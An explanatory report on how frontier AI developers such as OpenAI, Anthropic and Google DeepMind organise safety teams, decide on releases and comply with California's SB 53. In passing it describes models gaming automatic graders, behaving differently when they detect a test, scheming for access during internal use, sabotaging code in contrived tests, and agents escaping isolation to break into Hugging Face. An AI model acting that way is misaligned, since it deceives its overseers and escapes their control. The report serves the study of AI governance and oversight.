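# How safety is organised and overseen at large AI developers pursuing artificial general intelligence

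## What is a frontier AI developer, and what does safety work in one consist of?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and operate software. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. They sell their models to businesses and the public while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do.

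California's legislators defined frontier developers by computing power, a more precise measure than "most capable", when they enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers.

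AGI has no agreed threshold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes definitions from companies and their leaders. OpenAI's was "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Google DeepMind wrote of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". A system that equalled people at most desk work would meet DeepMind's definition but not Amodei's, so two companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. AGI is therefore a poor trigger for safety rules, and the rules that matter most here depend on computing power or particular dangerous abilities.

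### From training run to customer

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text and other data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it predicts the data well. At this point the staff know only roughly what the model will be able to do, and it could acquire a dangerous ability before anyone has measured it. The weights must also be protected from theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

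The developer next trains the model through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for succeeding at tasks such as repairing a broken program. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques used after the initial training. If the automatic checker that grades the model's work has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it and leave the program broken. The model also executes code and uses tools during this training, so the developer has to keep it in an isolated environment. Such isolation failed at more than one company in 2026, and agents broke into outside systems.

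Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before release. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, point out that an internal version may lack the public version's safeguards, may hold permissions that no customer would get, and may work on the company's most valuable task, research on the next model. In 2025 much of this was a forecast. By November 2026 Anthropic was describing such use to prospective shareholders. According to Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, produce training data, automate evaluations and safety audits, and write and review code. Since April, this internal use, valued at Anthropic's list prices, has been worth more than the monthly wage bill, excluding pay in shares.

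The safety questions at this stage are what the model is allowed to access and whether anyone would notice if it worked against its instructions. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend and could gather access and resources while helping with research. Anthropic raises a less dramatic possibility that may be just as hard to manage. A model that helps build its successor could pass on its own flaws, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate" in the new model, according to the account of Anthropic's prospectus in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

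Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, chooses restrictions, and writes a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with the model. It may also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to judge whether the restrictions will hold against everyone who tries to get round them. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that shows no dangerous abilities in testing may therefore be harmless, or it may have behaved differently because it detected the test.

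After release, the developer has to detect misuse and malfunction across a very large number of users and stop it quickly. New products have also changed what can go wrong. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. With the user's permission, they sign in to accounts on websites and pay for purchases. An agent with this access can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

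The stages overlap a good deal. Staff may use a model while colleagues are still training it, and companies keep modifying models they have already released.

### The kinds of safety function

A safety function is any part of the company whose job is to find, reduce or judge the risks of its models. Companies organise this work differently, but the same five kinds recur.

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. In a typical test, they give a model the chance to sabotage code in a controlled setting and watch what it does. Anthropic has run similar tests, and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) lists code sabotage, help with fraud and manipulation of information among the behaviours that appeared. Researchers contrive these settings, so a bad result shows that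 a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

Dangerous-capability testing examines what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Developers publish their approach in a safety framework, which covers how they test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests models, compared twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

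To see whether a model has reached a biological threshold, testers may run an uplift trial, which compares novices who attempt a relevant task with the model's help to novices who have only ordinary tools. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how well the model automated steps in acquiring a pathogen. The result of an uplift trial depends on which tools count as ordinary. OpenAI's "High" threshold, in the version that METR compared, is meaningful help to a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. A later baseline would include earlier chatbots, so each new model would appear to help less.

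Such tests can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make weapons.

Product safeguards and abuse response deal with the released model. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, isolating it or restricting who has access. For example, OpenAI requires the user to confirm every payment a dot makes. Abuse response starts when somebody gets past the safeguards. Companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups have used AI tools in cyber operations. An abuse team has to trace the accounts involved and close them.

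Information security protects the model weights and the company's other secrets. Some of the work is ordinary corporate security against unusually capable opponents. Anthropic warns investors about state-sponsored hackers, insiders under pressure to share data, and people who might take a job there under a false identity. Checking a new engineer's identity is therefore part of safety work.

Risk governance involves using these findings to make decisions and keeping records of them. This includes deciding whether a test result counts as crossing a threshold and writing down why. It also includes compiling the summary of risks from internal use that SB 53 requires large developers to send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer.

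### Running, challenging and auditing

Banks and many other firms that handle serious risks divide risk management among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The people who run an activity are responsible for its risks and operate the everyday controls. A separate group sets standards for them and challenges their judgement. Internal audit checks whether the controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks.

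For example, when a model will execute code during a reinforcement learning run, the engineers in charge of the run build the isolated environment and confirm that it blocks internet access. A risk team that does not share the engineers' deadline decides what evidence of isolation is good enough, and may also try to break out of the environment. Some months later, the internal auditors check the records of a sample of runs for proof that the tests took place and report their findings to the board.

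A team with "safety" in its name may do any of these jobs. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are running the activity, however careful they are. If the same researchers also decide that the refusals are reliable enough for release, nobody has challenged their work. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices, but does not prescribe this division of jobs or any other.

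Anthropic's use of Claude for evaluations and safety audits (technical checks on models, not internal audit) creates another problem. When one family of models writes much of the code and also helps check the result, a shared blind spot can cause both steps to miss the same flaw, and having different people responsible for each step does little to prevent this.

### Scale, and the risk that comes before any sale

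OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), but a monthly count includes people who use the app less than once a week.

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the three months to the end of September in the amended prospectus for its share sale. These interim accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Four such quarters would make about $68 billion a year, but Anthropic left the space for its October run rate blank. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed source for the $10 billion figure, but OpenAI's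 finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since given the same figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual pace at the end of November at about $50 billion, though this is a press figure, not one from published accounts. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, so the gap between them is less certain than these figures suggest.

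The most quoted number about work inside these companies is that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic took the number from internal records that no third party has verified, never defined a "contribution", and did not disclose how much of the code went into use without human changes. The number also helps Anthropic advertise the coding agent it sells. Even if the true share is much lower, Claude is doing a large part of the engineering at the company that develops it.

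A developer can face a severe risk before it has sold anything, because a model can attack a network or evade control while it is still inside the company. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

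Anthropic's amended prospectus warns about the same period in a model's life. The company expects that it "may imminently meet" its own framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, based on future models rather than current ones. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the data Anthropic uses to judge its pace arrive late, so it might recognise an acceleration only after it has happened. The article also reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build successors safely without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. Companies selling shares routinely list every danger they can think of, which is a reason to discount the general warnings in a prospectus, but Anthropic's statement that it may soon meet a threshold it wrote itself is more specific than those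 warnings.

This makes the revenue test in SB 53 look odd. A company that trained a frontier model, kept it in-house and earned nothing would have to report a critical safety incident to the state. But unless its affiliates had enough revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of the risks from internal use. None of the five companies named above is in that position. However, Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep more of their best systems in-house, because a lead in automated research helps a company extend that lead. Revenue would then be a worse guide to danger than it is now.

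### Who can hold a developer to account

- The board can overrule or replace management. At Anthropic a trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.
- Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test models or examine safety practices. An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the developer with access to internal systems. A developer may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove certain information from an evaluator's report.
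- Regulators can demand information. California's Office of Emergency Services must hear of a critical safety incident within 15 days of its discovery, and SB 53 carries civil penalties.
- Courts can hear claims from people whom a model has harmed, and Anthropic lists such lawsuits among its risks.
- Employees usually know first. From 2027 California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that certain employees make under the state's whistleblower rules.
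- Customers can take their money elsewhere. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026.
- Investors can refuse to buy, or sell. They cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, whose jointly held share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

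## Where do safety teams sit inside the company?

A developer can put its safety staff in a separate team with its own head, spread them through the research and product teams that build the models, or combine the two. OpenAI has tried several combinations since 2023. The choice affects how early safety staff see a model, what they work on, and which manager decides when they disagree with the people building it.

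### The case for each design

A separate safety team has its own budget and a head who does not have to ship the model. If her researchers find that a model sabotages code, she can take the result to the chief executive without first persuading the manager whose launch it threatens. Separation also protects work that will not be useful for years. Research on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves offers little to a product group six weeks from a release, and a manager in charge of both will be tempted to keep moving the researchers onto product work.

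Separate safety teams tend to fail because the rest of the company works without them. They see the model late, after colleagues have made the expensive decisions, so reporting almost any serious problem amounts to asking for a delay. They also depend on other managers for resources. Fortune (2024) reported, for example, that OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

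In an integrated structure, safety researchers work beside the engineers. Suppose the engineers' automatic checker would reward a model as much for deleting a program's tests as for passing them. A safety researcher on the team can point this out the same afternoon, when the fix takes an hour. A separate team might discover the behavior only in the finished model, and removing it would then take more training.

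Safety researchers integrated into other teams risk being gradually absorbed into those teams' work. Their manager sets their priorities, writes their performance reviews and wants the model released on time. Without anyone overruling them, they can end up with more work on the next release and less on everything else.

Integration can also split responsibility for the model as a whole. One specialist might accept a model's hacking ability because monitoring should catch any attack. Another might accept its ability to evade monitoring because it seems unlikely to do much damage unobserved. Each has found a problem that undermines the other's reasoning. Unless somebody has the job of comparing their judgements, the company may release a model that neither would have approved had they known what the other found.

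Much of the disagreement goes away once building safeguards and judging them are treated as separate jobs, as in the three lines of defence that banks use. A developer could sensibly put the people who build safeguards in its research teams, close to the model, and the people who judge those safeguards outside the research teams.

### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI began with a fairly clear division of labour. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products.

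OpenAI's Superalignment team was the protected, long-term kind. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Both left in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The team dissolved when he left. OpenAI told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. That is a respectable argument for integration, but OpenAI made it just after losing both leaders, so it may have chosen integration because it could no longer keep the team together.

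OpenAI next broke up its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage resigned in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and other teams absorbed the group. According to Fortune (2024), part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not specify where the remaining staff would go. An economist is well suited to studying how AGI would affect employment, but it is less clear who took over advising OpenAI's leaders on whether the company was ready.

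OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. This matters less than the team's name suggests, because OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". He left the company in July 2026.

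A copy of TechCrunch's account, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, made the closure look more serious. It described the team's work using a job advertisement for OpenAI's Alignment team, which researches how to make models follow human intent in adversarial or high-stakes situations. Platformer's description fits the team's name and Achiam's later job better. OpenAI closed a small group focused on its mission but probably kept its technical alignment research.

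Preparedness is the hardest of the four to assess, because OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether it still exists. OpenAI set it up in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, to evaluate catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting with more autonomy. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning in mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the team by 2025, when a spokesperson said preparedness work was now distributed across several teams. OpenAI later hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and he arrived in February 2026.

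In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its planned share sale, but then denied disbanding the team. According to Engadget's corrected article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head of Preparedness.

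Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts largely agree on the arrangement. In both, senior people handle separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In the original article, Constantin also observed that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

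OpenAI's reply answers part of this criticism, since Jain can see all the subjects. However, she also runs the rest of safety, whereas Scandinaro worked only on catastrophic risks. The company had already described the work as distributed the year before, so "disbanded" probably overstates how much changed in July. The loss of a full-time head still matters, because someone has to notice when results that are acceptable separately add up to an unacceptable risk.

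Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. In September, within about two months of the change, OpenAI gave its model Astra the company's first "Critical" cybersecurity rating, the top level of the framework that Preparedness had existed to apply.

### Who does the safety work at OpenAI now?

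Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI had made a larger change, merging safety and research under one executive. Zeff reported in Wired that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Jain replaced him as interim head, also under Glaese.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the reason was that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models faster and releasing them after shorter cycles. He told Wired that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

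This is a convincing case for integrating the people who build safeguards. If each release takes less time, a safety team that joins at the end has less time to change anything. But a faster schedule also leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake, which makes independent judgement more important. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. If that commentary is right, a dispute between safety staff and model developers that Glaese cannot settle goes next to the executive in charge of research, who is also responsible for getting the model finished.

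This problem predates the merger. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. She also says Heidecke's work covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems and the preparedness evaluations. One executive was therefore already responsible both for making models safer and for testing how dangerous they were. The summer's attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, came in the same month as the merger, too soon for the merger to be a likely cause.

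Over the summer, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, as well as Heidecke and Achiam. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists these departures and cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams that oversee alignment for the most powerful models. Departures alone do not prove that the structure is bad, since AI companies often poach one another's staff. But a safety leader a few months into the job will find it harder to delay a popular launch than one who has done it before.

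OpenAI has since brought back one experienced person, Mądry, who left in May 2026 and announced in October that he would return. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should shape OpenAI's strategy. This seems to restore some long-term thinking, but in a role alongside the chief scientist, and Infobae does not report that Mądry got his old team back. Also in October, David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, resigned, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, described in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

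OpenAI handles security separately. According to employees cited in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions. If isolation fails during testing, the failure can therefore concern both Glaese's staff, who study the model's behaviour, and Stuckey's, who protect the systems around it.

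Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave the fullest public list of teams during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* records his account, which the table combines with the later reports.

| Work | Who does it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Research and safety together | Mia Glaese | Zeff, July 2026 |
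| Guardrails and evaluations | Safety systems team under Saachi Jain | Musk–Altman updates; Zeff |
| Cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Research leaders under Jain, whom OpenAI did not name in its statement | Engadget, August 2026 |
| Training models to align with human values | Alignment team | Musk–Altman updates |
| The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour | Model policy team | Musk–Altman updates |
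| Investigations | Several other teams | Musk–Altman updates |
| Pace of progress and its meaning for strategy | Aleksander Mądry and Jakub Pachocki | Infobae, October 2026 |
| Day-to-day security decisions | Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, among others | Frenkel and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness | Other teams do some of it | Musk–Altman updates |

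The last row is the weakest because Kolter said that other teams had taken on some of the research, which leaves open how much of it OpenAI dropped. Research can continue with a few people even after losing its budget, leader and allocation of computing power.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers described separate groups for long-term and current work within one AI safety and alignment organisation, led by Anca Dragan. The AGI Safety and Alignment team studied how to supervise and understand more capable systems, and also ran dangerous-capability tests for the Frontier Safety Framework. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Another group, Gemini Safety, trained the current Gemini models to behave safely.

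This arrangement lets long-term researchers work alongside colleagues who work directly on the product, without joining the product team themselves. However, Dragan was responsible for both safety training and the dangerous-capability tests, much as Heidecke was at OpenAI. The company's leadership may also have changed since then, as Fortune (2026) mentioned in passing in August that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as Google DeepMind's chief executive.

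Anthropic had several specialised teams by 2025. Alignment Science looked for ways models might pursue unintended goals, and Interpretability studied the computations inside them. The Frontier Red Team tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Safeguards dealt with misuse of released products. Leike joined Anthropic to lead alignment research soon after leaving OpenAI. These teams do most of the jobs that OpenAI has moved around since 2023, but their duties alone do not show whether the red team's manager also has to deliver the model.

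Meta was early to integrate its responsible AI staff into other teams, breaking up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moving most members into its generative AI product group and others into AI infrastructure. In 2025 it reorganised its AI work under a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the 2023 arrangement is a poor guide to current reporting lines.

xAI's 2025 risk management framework proposed "risk owners", people with responsibility for particular dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's research leaders for cyber and biological risks are a similar idea. A named owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is handling a problem, but the owner still needs staff and enough authority to make colleagues change their plans.

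None of these four descriptions dates from late 2026 or gives the complete reporting line from the safety researchers to the chief executive. California's SB 53 does not obviously require companies to disclose this, since a large developer can describe its governance practices without publishing an organisation chart. OpenAI's reporting lines are clearer mostly because Wired obtained Chen's memo and reporters kept asking about the people who left.

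### How many people work on safety?

Estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI vary widely, partly because people count different things. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the number of staff there working on AGI safety, by which he meant the long-term risks of AGI, had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). Kolter said in the Musk case that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and the work he listed included guardrails, model policy and investigations.

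Kolter's figure of 200 would include a specialist who tests whether ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests, but Kokotajlo's figure of 16 probably would not, so the two figures are not evidence of growth. Both men could be right, because OpenAI could have a large product-safety staff but few people studying how to control systems more capable than any that exist.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson looked across the industry in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called this "a rough estimate" of how the companies are staffed. An airliner on that route carries perhaps 200 to 400 people, so Kolter's 200 at OpenAI alone would fill half the plane or more. Olson was therefore probably using a narrower definition than Kolter, or one of the estimates is well off. Her comparison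 is good evidence that safety is a small part of the workforce at these companies, but it is too loose to rank them.

Job titles make counts of safety staff even less reliable. A count of staff with "alignment" in their team's name would have included the seven people in Mission Alignment, who promoted OpenAI's mission. It could also miss an engineer who builds the isolated environment for a training run, even though a mistake in that work could let a model reach the internet. Titles can also change without any change in the work. Glaese's title gained the word "safety" when OpenAI merged two parts of the company, but the merger did not by itself add any safety research.

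Headcount also leaves out automation and computing power, which limits how many experiments researchers can run. Anthropic uses Claude for part of its evaluations and safety audits, so it could run more tests with fewer people. Influence matters too, since 20 people who can get a release postponed may do more for safety than 200 who hear about it a week before. A more useful account would give the computing power available for safety research, how long before release the testers get the final model, and how often their findings have changed a launch.

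## Who decides whether a model may be trained, used internally or released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. A group of senior colleagues advises him, and the board can reverse his decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind give the equivalent roles to different people, but also decide in-house. All three set out their decision process in a safety framework. The company names a risk, defines the level of ability at which it becomes serious, and tests each model for that ability. If a model reaches that level, the company adds safeguards, and someone decides whether they are good enough.

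### From a named risk to two reports

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company first chooses which risks to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

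The choice of areas matters because a risk outside the three does not normally trigger the rest of the procedure. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now deals with it through its usage rules. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because studying them fully requires access to classified information.

Each area has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, while one with "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given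 only a general goal. In AI self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability would be progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to release it. Until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

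Staff run automated tests to check whether a model reaches scores, fixed in advance, that indicate it may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that hardly ever refuses requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would find ways round the refusals. Even then, they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a laboratory study.

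No test score automatically decides whether a model may be trained, used internally or released, so someone has to judge all the evidence together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, gives one reason: some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has.

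A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how the harm could happen, which safeguards block each route, how well they work and what risk remains. If the risk is misuse, OpenAI might argue that users cannot get the model to help them cause harm, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the risk is a model acting on its own, the company might argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would stop it, or that it cannot access anything it could damage.

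The weak point in OpenAI's framework is that it sets no general level of confidence for judging whether safeguards work. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI says it will choose a measure of success for each one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, finds the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but objects to this gap and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A single number for every safeguard would probably be meaningless, since refusals and identity checks fail in different ways. But without any stated level of confidence, two reviewers could both follow the rules, read the same report and still disagree about releasing the model.

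### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI?

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It sends its recommendation, with reasons, to OpenAI's chief executive or his designate, who may reject it.

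The group also cannot stop a launch by withholding its opinion. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. In the three lines of defence model, the group challenges the people who run the activity, but the executive it most often challenges decides whether its members keep their seats.

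If the chief executive ignored the group, there would be some record of it within the company. OpenAI undertakes to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The public would have less information, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model but does not promise to disclose that it overrode its advisers.

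OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. The argument for this clause is that a safeguard achieves less if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. However, OpenAI itself judges whether these conditions hold, and it would gain from a faster launch.

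Stopping a training run can involve much more junior people. Under rules described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas in a launch decision advisers have to persuade an executive to wait.

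### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, high-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors.

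Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and sets lower "alert thresholds" in its tests to warn it before a model reaches one of those levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company writes a response plan for one or more internal councils to approve.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compared | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 |
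| Trigger | High or Critical capability | Capability thresholds | Alert thresholds for Critical Capability Levels |
| Evidence for the decision | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability and safeguards reports; Risk Reports since February 2026 | Test results and a response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council, alone or together |
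| Higher review | Board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision; the board can reverse it | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in high-risk cases | More than one council may review the same plan |
| Account | OpenAI | *All the lab's AI safety plans* | *All the lab's AI safety plans* |

Anthropic has since replaced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy shown in the table. Its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes version 3.0, which has been in force since 24 February 2026 and relies on Risk Reports and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps". The sign-off steps may also have changed, so the Anthropic column is the most likely to be out of date.

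On paper, Google DeepMind's councils have more power than OpenAI's advisers, because they approve the plan for responding to the danger instead of only commenting on it. Approving that plan is not quite the same as approving a release, however. The policy also lists the councils after "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so it does not fix in advance which council must agree. OpenAI's arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for the result.

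Loose wording of this kind matters more now that laws refer to these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. A regulator can check whether a company kept a precise promise, but almost any meeting would satisfy a promise that some appropriate body will look at a plan.

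### The review before each new stage

OpenAI's 2025 framework has much more detail on releases than on earlier decisions. It applies to significant agents that only employees will use if they are a substantial advance in capability, but it mostly doesn't cover training until a model looks likely to become Critical. This left a large gap, which the company discovered in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

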